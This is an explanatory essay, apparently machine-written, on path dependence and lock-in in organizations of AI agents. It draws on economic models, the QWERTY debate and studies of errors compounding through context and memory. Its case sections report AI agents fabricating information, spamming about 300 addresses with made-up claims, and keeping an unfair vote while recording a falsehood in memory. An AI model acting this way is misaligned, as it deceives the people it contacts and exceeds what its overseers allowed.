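# Path dependence and lock-in of early decisions in self-directing AI organizations

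## What lock-in means, and how AI organizations build on their own work

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop: it acts, sees the result and acts again. Its tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or a company credit card. An agent asked to open a shop keeps contacting suppliers and placing orders until the shop is open or something stops it, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. A self-directing AI organization is a group of such agents that sets its own tasks, methods and working rules within a broad goal, with little day-to-day direction from humans.

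An organization like this works mostly from material it produced itself. On Tuesday an agent reads notes from Monday, runs code that another agent wrote last month and follows a rule the group adopted in its first week. This saves a lot of work, but it also exposes the organization to path dependence, which means that later events depend on the course of earlier ones and not only on present conditions. Path dependence can become lock-in, a state in which switching away from an option takes more resources than those who could switch are willing to use, even if another option would have been better. The resources needed to replace a decision are its revision cost, which includes the work of finding and repairing the decision's dependents. Dependents are later pieces of work that assume the decision and must change if it changes.

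### Two ways to file a customer

Suppose a group of agents runs a company that sells bicycle parts online. In its first week it has eleven customers, and one agent has to pick a format for their records. Format A identifies each customer by email address. Format B gives each customer a number and stores the email address as one detail among others. A is a little quicker to set up, since every order already includes an email address. B copes better when customers change their email address, because A would treat them as new customers. A would also treat a couple who share an address as one customer. The agent picks A, writes a line about it in a shared file and moves on to shipping rates.

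That week, switching to B would mean editing eleven records. A year later, the billing script, the returns procedure and the newsletter all look up customers by email address, and each would need repair. Whether the company is locked in by then depends on what the repair costs and how much the company would pay to stop mixing up customers. Nobody knew either amount in week one.

### What it means for history to matter

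If the company still uses A after a year, several different things may be true of it. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complained that the phrase had become a trendy way to say that history matters, and offered formal definitions. A history h_t records what has happened up to time t, and a rule G_t turns that history into the next outcome, x_{t+1} = G_t(h_t), either with certainty or as a set of probabilities. The definitions don't require the chooser to be a person, so they also apply to AI agents. Page's examples from politics and technology illustrate the definitions but are not evidence about how agents behave.

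Page calls a process outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened earlier or on the period itself. In early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so who held office at any moment depended on who had already served, but in the long run each man served about equally often. A process is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes itself depends on the past. In Page's simplest example, an urn holds one maroon ball and one brown, and the first draw decides which ball stays in the urn, so every later draw repeats it. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. A log in which each of the company's agents copies the format of the previous file is therefore evidence of outcome dependence, but the company might have ended up with A anyway.

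Page distinguishes processes that depend only on the count of past events from those that also depend on their order. Page calls the first kind "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") and reserves "path dependence" for the second, though ordinary usage applies that term to both. Jurors, for example, often state their opinions one after another. The process is phat-dependent if a juror weighs only how many others have said "guilty" and how many "innocent", and path-dependent if the juror also considers who spoke first. Similarly, an agent that finds three files in format A and one in B shows phat dependence if it goes with the majority, and path dependence if it copies the oldest file on the assumption that whoever wrote it had a reason.

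Processes also differ in which part of the past affects their outcomes. Under early path dependence, everything after some date depends only on what happened before it. Under recent path dependence, outcomes depend only on the most recent events. An example is Page's Forgetting Process, an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the same colour as the one drawn, and the added ball is removed after a fixed number of rounds. An agent that can read only its last few hours of work is in a similar position.

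Page thinks students of history neglect the Ergodic Theorem, which sets a high bar for claims about the long run. Under this theorem, a process has the same long-run distribution wherever it starts if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving among them, and some route from every state to every other. So the company's first week can determine its distant future only if one of these conditions fails. It may become impossible to return from A to B. More plausibly, the rules change, because each new script that assumes A makes a move to B less likely. Even if they all hold, the return may be so slow that the eventual equilibrium is useless as a prediction, as Page says of systems with very many states, and a company that would take four centuries to return to B is locked in for all practical purposes.

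Page defines lock-in itself a little differently, as one choice becoming better than any other because enough people have already made it. On that definition the company is right to stay with A. The cost-based definition also covers a company that would do better with B from tomorrow, if only the change were free. (Many economists, W. Brian Arthur among them, explain such effects by increasing returns, where an option pays more the more often people have already chosen it; Page denies that the two must go together.)

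### A lasting choice need not be a mistake

A century ago cars ran on gasoline, steam or electricity, and electric cars at first outsold gasoline ones. All three technologies improved with adoption, as production costs fell and supply networks grew, but gasoline gained the most. Drivers could carry it in a can, and it was easy to get to farms. Most Americans lived in the country then, while the limited electricity supply was in the cities. Page guesses that gasoline would probably win almost every time if history ran again a million times. Nobody can check this, but the case shows how a choice can last for generations even if early accidents didn't cause its success.

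The survival of format A therefore doesn't prove that it was a mistake. A may have lasted because it suits a small shop whose customers seldom change their email address. A mistake can also last without path dependence, and this possibility deserves more attention with AI agents than with people. If all the company's agents run on the same model, and that model tends to choose email addresses, starting over from week one might produce A every time. Anyone who calls A a locked-in error has to show that B would have been better and that the revision cost now exceeds what the company will pay. If they also blame the first week, they have to show that a rerun could have ended in B.

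### Where past output goes, and what reads it again

A language model retains nothing between sessions except what it learned in training. Past work can affect an agent only through stored records, and only when something reads those records again.

| Store | What it holds | What reads it again |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text a model has before it when it produces its next output: instructions, recent messages, results of its last actions | The model, at every step, until the text drops out or a summary replaces it |
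| Memory | Records an agent stores outside the model | Usually the same agent, at the start of a session or when it searches |
| Shared code and documents | Scripts, spreadsheets, web pages, handover notes | Agents that open or edit them; for code, also the computer that runs it |
| Recorded decisions | Votes, approvals, minutes | Agents that face a similar question or a request to reopen the old one |
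| Written rules | Handbooks, policies, constitutions | Agents that consult them before acting, or software that inserts them into each prompt |
| Training data | Earlier output on which developers train a later model | The training process, after which the model carries the effect into every task |

The stores differ in how reliably their contents get used. Anything in an agent's context can affect its next output. Code runs without an agent reading it, so the company's billing script applies format A every night. A handbook has no effect until an agent opens it. Training is the hardest to inspect because it leaves no line to find and delete. The company could remove format A from every file and still have agents that tend to use it.

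### The AI Village

The AI Village, a public experiment, shows most of these stores in use. In it, the AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do, gives a group of agents a common goal and lets viewers watch. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account by Kozobarich, describes the experiment's growth from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' own account by Tekofsky, covers April to December 2025, when 19 models, most from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, worked on 16 goals ranging from raising money for charity to finding readers on Substack.

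Each agent has its own computer, a Google workspace, and access to the internet and the group chat. At the start of a session it receives a prompt with its identity, its goal, recent chat and its memory file. It then takes one action at a time, and after 40 actions it has to decide what to add to memory. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and works from the summary, which tends to keep conclusions but omit doubts.

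Recorded decisions can persist after the reasons for them no longer hold. In one game, some agents were secret saboteurs and the group could vote suspects out. The group voted out an agent named Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day, Kozobarich reports, an administrator explained that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them noted in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A second vote could hardly have taken much effort, so the effort of reversing the decision does not explain why it lasted.

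Written rules can also accumulate. Kozobarich also describes an experiment outside the Village in which the political scientist Andy Hall had agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents ended up spending more time on process than on policy.

Much of what the Village agents write goes unread, though. They write onboarding guides without pointing new agents to them, and they rediscover lessons they had already written down, even though they can search the Village's history. TerraLingua, a study that placed agents in a simulated world where they could leave texts behind, found that the texts made information more stable when later agents read and reworked them, but had little effect otherwise. The volume of an organization's records is therefore a poor guide to how strongly its past constrains it.

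It is hard to establish whether any habit in the Village is path-dependent, because each model has one running copy with one memory. During a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro logged repeated interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would be a system bug too. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same pattern, but the Village had no second copy to compare. The organisers did repeat another goal, a contest to play the most games in a week, without letting agents share information in the chat. The agents stuck with whatever game they landed on first. This at least suggests path dependence, since quitting a game takes almost no effort, but Tekofsky is right to call events in the Village existence proofs rather than measurements.

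### Businesses that agents run, and what humans still decide

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened two agent-run businesses in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease for the first, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the instruction to make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. The second is a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Each business is run by a small organization of agents, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

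Neither business has done well. The shop had made sales but no profit by August. By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to an Associated Press report cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

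The best-documented problem at the café is close to the opposite of lock-in. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to old orders dropping out of the agent's context and not being restored. This is an example of Page's Forgetting Process. An organization's memory stores can lose a good decision as easily as they can preserve a bad one.

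Something similar happened at the shop, where humans were still closely involved, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, speaks of businesses with no human decision-makers. In August the company announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, but *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory". Andon staff asked Luna to look for its own rules. According to *And finally… misanthropic* in Scottish Legal News, a staff member also told Luna about earlier warnings, and it first proposed a formal warning, then agreed to dismissal only after more prompting. People at Andon, which is the legal employer, then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

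By contrast, *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the AI agent Luna, describes an agent handling routine business itself. Luna says that on the shop's thirteenth day of trading it was making dozens of decisions a day, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules that no human approved first. It referred a broken checkout tool to "the Board", meaning the humans. The post is Luna's own account and reads as publicity, but the division of labour it describes fits the other reports.

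In the Village, the organizers decide which agents stay and assign most goals, although the agents choose their own every few weeks. The organizers removed OpenAI's o3 after it spread invented information for months. They also told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages after discovering that some had tried to email about 300 addresses, and that most of the emails contained fabricated claims. These interventions are external checks, which test a decision against something the organization did not produce. External checks work on what outsiders can see, such as a shop with its door shut or a stranger's complaint about spam.

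The bicycle-parts company is more self-directing than the Village or Andon's shops. Its owners have set one goal, to sell parts at a profit, and once a quarter they look at the accounts, which don't show the format of the customer records.

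## How increasing returns turn an early lead into lock-in

The bicycle-parts company chooses a record format many times after its first week, because every new tool that handles customers needs one. The agent building each tool can see what earlier agents used. If each use of a format makes it more worth using again, the company has increasing returns, and a lead of a few tools may settle the choice for good. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used a model simple enough to work through by hand to show how this happens.

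### When an agent gives up the format it prefers

In Arthur's model, adopters arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each takes whichever pays more at that moment and keeps it from then on. Adopters of type R naturally prefer A and those of type S prefer B, but both types also gain from earlier adoptions:

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
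| S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adoptions of each technology, and r and s are the amounts each one adds to the payoff. The natural preferences mean that a_R > b_R and a_S < b_S.

In the company, an adopter is an agent building a tool. Suppose R agents build tools like checkout pages, where the customer's email address is already available, so format A is worth 10 points more to them than B. S agents build tools like warranty registers, which track a customer for years, so B is worth 4 points more to them than A. Each earlier tool in a format adds 2 points to that format's value because it leaves tested code to copy, so r = s = 2. If each type of agent builds half the tools, A is the better format for the company as a whole under these made-up figures, and the risk is lock-in to B.

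Write d for A's lead, n_A − n_B. An S agent picks A if

a_S + 2n_A > b_S + 2n_B,

which rearranges to 2d > b_S − a_S, or 2d > 4. At a lead of 2 the formats pay the same, and if the agent settles ties by its natural preference, it still picks B. At a lead of 3 it switches to A. An R agent picks B if −2d > 10, so it switches once B leads by 6. In general, S gives up B when A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, and R gives up A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Strong preferences push these thresholds out and strong returns pull them in.

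### The lead as a random walk

Until the lead reaches one of the thresholds, every R agent picks A and every S agent picks B, so A's lead rises by one when an R agent arrives and falls by one when an S agent does. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order of arrival. For this observer, the next adopter is equally likely to be R or S, so the lead moves like a gambler's winnings on repeated tosses of a fair coin.

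Once d reaches 3, S agents also pick A, so every later choice adds to A's lead. The same happens in B's favour at d = −6. Mathematicians call these thresholds absorbing barriers.

To find the chance that A wins, let p(d) be that chance when the lead is d. One step later the lead is d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so p(d) is the average of p(d + 1) and p(d − 1). A quantity that always equals the average of its two neighbours lies on a straight line. This one runs from 0 at d = −6 to 1 at d = 3, which gives

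p(d) = (d + 6)/9.

When neither format starts ahead, A locks in with probability 2/3, so the worse format, B, takes over in one company out of three even though every agent chose sensibly.

The average number of choices before lock-in can be calculated from d². Each choice raises the expected value of d² by exactly one, because the average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1. The average number of choices therefore equals the average of d² at lock-in, which is (2/3)·9 + (1/3)·36 = 18. Individual runs vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 16 choices. One run in eight opens with three R agents in a row and locks in after three choices.

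If an R agent builds the first tool, A's chance of winning rises from 6/9 to 7/9, and if an S agent builds it, A's chance falls to 5/9. The mix of work matters more. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical summary, extends the calculation to uneven mixes. If q is the number of S agents per R agent, A's chance from a level start is (1 − q⁶)/(1 − q⁹). A wins about 94 percent of the time with 60 percent R agents, and about 28 percent with 40 percent. The random order in which agents build therefore has the most influence when the two options suit about the same number of jobs.

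### Constant and diminishing returns

None of this happens if earlier tools add nothing (r = s = 0). R agents then always pick A, S agents always pick B, and the lead has no barriers. The lead's typical distance from zero still grows, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of choices. If A leads by d, its share of all n tools is 1/2 + d/(2n). After 100 choices, a typical lead is about 10, which puts the share 5 percentage points from 50%. After 10,000 choices, a typical lead is about 100, and the share is only 0.5 points from 50%.

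Returns can also diminish. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which costs more as good dam sites run out. If each earlier tool lowered its format's payoff by 2 points, perhaps because all the tools share one slow lookup service, the switching rule would reverse. R agents would leave A once A led by 6, and S agents would leave B once B led by 3.

| Returns | r and s | What the lead does | A's long-run share |
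|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | Wanders without limit, but slowly | One half |
| Diminishing | −2 | Turns back at 6 and at −3 | One half |
| Increasing | 2 | Reaches 3 or −6, then keeps growing | All or nothing |

Arthur draws four properties from the increasing-returns case, one of which is that the outcome can be inefficient. If B takes over, each R agent loses 10 points and each S agent gains 4 compared with A everywhere, an average loss of 3 points per tool.

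The outcome is also inflexible, in that small incentives stop working. When B has just reached its lead of 6, an R agent gains only 2 points by picking B over A, so a bonus of 3 points for using A would change its choice. Twenty tools later, B leads by 26 and the same agent gains 42 points by picking B, so the 3-point bonus would no longer work. Arthur concludes that timing is crucial under increasing returns, and that an authority with a clear favourite does best to support it from the outset. A late subsidy either fails or, if it is large enough to work, drives the other option out instead.

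The process is unpredictable, meaning that an observer who knows all the payoffs still can't forecast the result. The observer can say that one format will win and that the odds are two to one, but not which format it will be. The process is also non-ergodic, meaning that early events don't average out. The Ergodic Theorem doesn't apply because the process can't return once it crosses an absorbing barrier.

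Lock-in can also happen without chance. If all adopters are of one type, their order of arrival makes no difference, and the option that pays more at the start always wins, even if another would pay more in the long run. The economic historian Puffert reproduces a payoff table from Arthur's reworked model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Technology A pays 10 to its first adopter and 1 more for every ten earlier adoptions. B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The two would pay the same after thirty adoptions each, and B would pay more after that. But each adopter in turn finds that A pays more, so nobody adopts B. A hundred adopters of A receive 1,495 points in total, while a hundred adopters of B would have received 1,885.

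### Urns, and how many old files an agent looks at

In Arthur's model, adopters know every payoff. Urn models better suit an agent in a hurry, which may know only what earlier agents did. The Pólya urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown, and each draw returns the ball along with another of the same colour. Early draws have a lasting effect, but the urn doesn't have to fill up with one colour. Maroon's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. Page would call this standard example of path dependence only "phat-dependent", because the order of past draws doesn't affect the odds of later ones.

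In a generalized urn, the chance that the next ball added is maroon can be any function f(x) of the current share x of maroon balls. The share tends to rise where f(x) is above x and fall where it is below, so it can settle only where the two are equal. Such a point is stable if the share drifts back after a small disturbance. If the share drifts away instead, the probability that it settles there is zero.

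Dosi and Kaniovski (1994), in *On "Badly Behaved" Dynamics*, apply this to adopters who ask an odd number of earlier users what they chose and follow the majority. With three users the chance of choosing A is

f(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x).

If technology A has 60 percent of past choices, the next adopter picks it with probability 0.648, so A's share tends to grow. At 40 percent, the probability is 0.352, so A's share tends to shrink. At 50 percent, the probability equals the share, but this even split is unstable, and one technology ends up with the whole market.

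An agent that copies one old file at random follows the Pólya urn, since f(x) = x, and the company could end up with any mixture of formats. An agent that opens three files and goes with the majority pushes the company towards a single format, even though checking three files seems more careful than checking one. This happens even if neither format improves with use. Dosi and Kaniovski remark that gathering information this way has much the same dynamic effect as technological increasing returns, and it can also start an information cascade. An agent that goes with the minority instead pushes the company towards an even split.

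### Lock-in without increasing returns

Page goes further and uses two more urn models to argue that increasing returns are neither sufficient nor necessary for the past to shape the long run.

An urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which on the first draw raises maroon's share from a third to two fifths. Drawing brown in round t adds 2t brown balls, so later brown draws add more. Drawing either colour makes it more likely to be drawn again, so both have increasing returns. But brown's are so much stronger that brown comes to dominate in every run, whatever the early draws were.

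The other urn has four colours. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one, and green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But someone who couldn't tell red from maroon or green from brown would see an ordinary Pólya urn, and the balance between the two pairs depends on the early draws. Decisions in an organization can reinforce each other in the same way. A billing script that looks customers up by email address creates a need for a tool that merges duplicate customers, and once the tool exists, the next email-based script is easier to justify.

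Page thinks that constraints, rather than increasing returns, usually cause path dependence, because they make one choice interfere with another. In one of Page's examples, a salesperson visits five people at random and offers each a typewriter with either keyboard Q or keyboard Z for $5. Person i values a keyboard at 2i dollars, plus $2 for every copy of it already sold. Early sales of Q make more people want Q but don't affect demand for Z, so everybody eventually owns both. If the bonus is removed and each sale of one keyboard instead lowers the value of the other by $2, the long-run outcome depends on who buys what first, even though neither keyboard gains from its own popularity. If persons 5 and 4 both start with Q, person 3 will buy only Q, and after that nobody buys Z. If person 5 starts with Q and person 4 with Z, the group ends up with one Q and two Zs.

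This corrects the usual summary of Arthur's model more than the model itself, because Arthur's adopters take one technology and keep it. Page notes that a single chance to buy works like a negative effect between the options. The bicycle-parts company could weaken that constraint by storing both a number and an email address for every customer, but it would still have to decide which one each script looks up. Page also counts limits on money, time, space and people's minds as constraints. An agent's context is limited too, so a prompt full of email-based examples has less room for others.

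### The dispute over QWERTY

Economists have debated these ideas mostly through the example of the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873, and by 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival designs without typebars had no jamming problem, and some used a keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, holds the letters for more than 70 percent of English words. Yet by about 1905 the main makers of these rival machines were offering QWERTY too.

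David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed around Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth more if typists knew its layout, and a layout was worth learning if offices had the machines (David calls this technical interrelatedness). The cost of the whole system fell as more people used it. Typists couldn't easily unlearn their skill, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David compares the process to a generalized urn in which one colour eventually takes over, and concludes that the industry standardized too early on "the wrong system". The evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the extra speed of a later layout, the Dvorak keyboard, reportedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

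Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. In *An Overview of Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1997) say that a Navy study was rigged in favour of the Dvorak layout and that its inventor, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, supervised the work. The ergonomic studies they prefer put the layout's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. They add that if there had been a real gain, a large employer of typists could have retrained its own staff and kept it.

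Their wider complaint is that economists use one term for three different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate them by degree:

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects, but no harm results. The company picks A and A is as good as B.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. The company picks A when it has eleven customers, and only later learns how often people change their email address.
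- Third-degree: a better outcome was feasible, and people knew enough to reach it, but they didn't. The company has worked out that moving to B would pay for itself and still doesn't move.

They accept that the first two are common and argue that only the third would be a market failure. In their view, third-degree cases are rare because somebody can usually profit from correcting them. In Arthur's example with identical adopters, an owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. Buyers who knew the whole payoff table could also agree to choose B.

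How much foresight would help depends on how one reads the table. Margolis and Liebowitz assume that an adopter's payoff depends on the total number of adopters, so an early buyer of B gains when others follow. In Arthur's model it depends only on earlier adoptions, so the first buyer of B gets 4 instead of 10 whatever happens later. The first thirty adopters lose 93 points between them, and the next seventy gain 483. Compensating the early adopters out of those gains would be well worth doing, but it requires someone who can collect from later adopters. Arthur also found, in the 1989 version, that foresight can make things worse, because rational expectations about other people's choices can strengthen lock-in. David makes a similar point about keyboards that win because buyers expect them to.

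Replies to Liebowitz and Margolis mostly dispute what the argument was about. Puffert holds that advocates of path dependence usually had imperfect foresight in mind, and that market failure was never their main concern. Puffert also observes that the critics never answered David's account of how typing lessons spread QWERTY. They said manufacturers could have offered training on other layouts but did not show that any had done so in the crucial years. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. On the other side, Kay (2013) argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the technical problems of their time.

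Puffert accepts the critics' claim that retraining everyone would cost more than it gained. QWERTY is therefore a fairly good example of history influencing which standard wins, but a poor example of an expensive mistake. Video recorders don't show an early lead turning into lock-in, because Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start over VHS and lost. Margolis and Liebowitz attribute the loss to Beta cassettes being too short for a film or a football game. Puffert reports other research finding that dealers also backed VHS because they saw others doing so, which means that feedback helped to overturn Beta's early lead.

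Britain's small coal wagons make a stronger case for lock-in. They stayed in use until the mid-twentieth century, and Puffert cites estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the rules obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalized coal and the railways. The historian Va Nee Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as suited to small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from such deliveries.

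Most of the lock-in that could trouble the bicycle-parts company would be second-degree, and Liebowitz and Margolis would not call it inefficient in any meaningful sense. That is a reasonable way to judge the agent that chose the format. It is less helpful to someone still designing the company, who can't know which early choices will turn out badly but can influence how hard they will be to change.

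### Which assumptions fit AI agents

Arthur's model and the histories of keyboards and coal wagons show what to expect of AI agents that meet the model's conditions. They are not evidence about how AI agents behave, because the model is mathematical and the histories are about people and firms.

Several conditions for lock-in apply to agents that reuse what worked. An agent told to finish a warranty register has little reason to consider tools that others will build next year, so it compares current payoffs, like Arthur's adopters. Tested code makes a format easier to use again. And no agent owns format B or profits from promoting it. Margolis and Liebowitz themselves expect bad arrangements to last longer outside markets, where nobody owns the alternatives and people can't make voluntary deals. The company has one advantage over the typists and the collieries because a single owner bears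 all the costs. It could accept a loss on the first thirty tools to do better on the next seventy, if somebody worked out the payoffs.

The even mix of R and S agents is more doubtful. Differences between the agents' jobs may create it, but if the agents share one model and its tendencies affect their choice of format more than their jobs do, they are all of one type, and chance plays no part in which format wins.

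Returns can't keep growing at 2 points per tool either, because a tenth working copy of a lookup function adds little when there are already nine. Arthur notes that both technologies can stay in use if returns level off. If a format's bonus stopped growing at 8 points, R agents would never abandon A, which they prefer by 10 points.

Agents also differ from Arthur's adopters in how much of the past they can use. Suppose an agent benefits only from tools it can find, and finds only the most recent ones. If it sees the last two tools, A can never have a visible lead of 3, so S agents keep choosing B and neither format locks in. If it sees the last five, A eventually locks in, but B can't because it needs a visible lead of 6. If it sees six or more, either format can lock in, so on these numbers a longer memory makes it possible for the worse format to win.

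The assumption that adopters keep what they chose fits worst, because an agent can convert last month's checkout page tonight. But the ability to convert doesn't by itself end lock-in. Suppose the company has twenty tools, ten of type R and ten of type S, all in format B, and that payoffs depend on how many tools use a format now. An R agent that converts only its own tool to A gains 10 points but loses 2 for each of the other nineteen tools, a net loss of 28. Converting all twenty together gains 100 points on the R tools and loses 40 on the S tools, a net gain of 60. The company is locked in if the conversion takes more than 60 points' worth of work. If it takes less and the company still uses B, that is probably because each agent looks after one tool and none has the job of comparing formats for all twenty.

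## How an agent's errors return through context, memory and training

In Arthur's model, an adopter repeats an earlier choice because doing so benefits the adopter. An AI agent can also repeat a mistake that has no benefit, because its model reads its own past output and tends to continue in the same way. If the mistake is only in the agent's context, the effect ends with the session. It lasts longer if the agent saves the mistake to memory, and longer still if developers train a later model on it.

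### Context: errors that make more errors likely

A language model learns largely by predicting how text continues. If its context contains wrong sums, more wrong sums are a plausible continuation, even when the model made the earlier mistakes itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning and test it with a running sum. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives one word, adds its value to the sum and reports the result. The prompt supplies the plan and the facts, so the model doesn't have to work out or recall either.

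If a model got each turn right with the same probability p, it would complete t turns without a mistake with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, that probability falls to one half after 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the first experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also dropped as the task went on, even though one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, whether or not that sum was right.

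The decline could come from the length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length plays a part. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Bigger models lost much less accuracy to length, and the largest ones tested (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But they too got worse as the share of errors rose.

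Training models to reason removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards a model for solving the task rather than for continuing the text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers. Telling an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their earlier sums had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

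Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped. This works for a running sum, where the model needs only the last total, but it is risky when running a business, as in the case of the Stockholm café's 3,000 rubber gloves. Reasoning afresh is limited in a similar way because it requires the original inputs. An agent that finds only the line "customer records use format A" can't reconsider the choice from the evidence, however well it reasons.

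Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a related test on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off. The model kept a ledger, numbering each record one higher than the last. Left alone, it made no numbering error in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a line stating the true number preceded every later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. Unlike in the running-sum task, where old errors made new ones more frequent, the model here counted correctly from a wrong number, which is closer to what happens when an organization builds on a bad decision. The external check that fixed the error relied on a program that had the correct count, and Serval's results left open whether a single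 reminder would be enough.

Both tasks are artificial. For a more realistic test, Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of agents that had failed on three standard benchmarks. They judged that about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based house), 33 percent in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 20 percent in GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning. In one log, an early entry left out which objects the agent had already looked at, and every later entry did the same. The percentages are rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, deciding which steps in such logs were wrong is a matter of judgement.

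### Memory: following stored experience

An agent with a memory typically stores each task along with what it did, and looks up the most similar old tasks when a new one arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, a pattern they call experience-following. This is useful when the old output was right, but it also carries old errors into new tasks.

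The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini in three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted a path for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples in memory and then followed one of four policies for adding its own work.

| What the agent adds to memory | Health records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
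|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that agrees with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

An agent that saved everything did worse than one that learned nothing. The researchers also compared the driving agent with a version in which they replaced each retrieved output with the true path. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on a language model to approve what it saved, so the errors were accumulating rather than merely persisting.

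The last row of the table represents a careful human reviewer, and it shows how much depends on the reviewer. The effect of deletion also depends on who reviews the results. When Xiong and colleagues deleted memory records that had repeatedly led to poor results, accuracy on health records rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent if the researchers used known answers to judge the results. When a language model judged them, the same policy cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. An organization that relies on its own judgement to review its memory may delete the wrong records.

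GPT-4o-mini is old and small, but the problem also occurs with a stronger model. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a series of 450 programming tasks and two existing memory systems that keep adding lessons. Both systems helped at first. Later, the agent scored lower with them than with no memory, both on the first 50 tasks of the series and on 50 tasks it had never seen. Bad lessons may have misled it, or good ones may have become hard to find among hundreds of others. The researchers mention both possibilities but didn't separate their effects.

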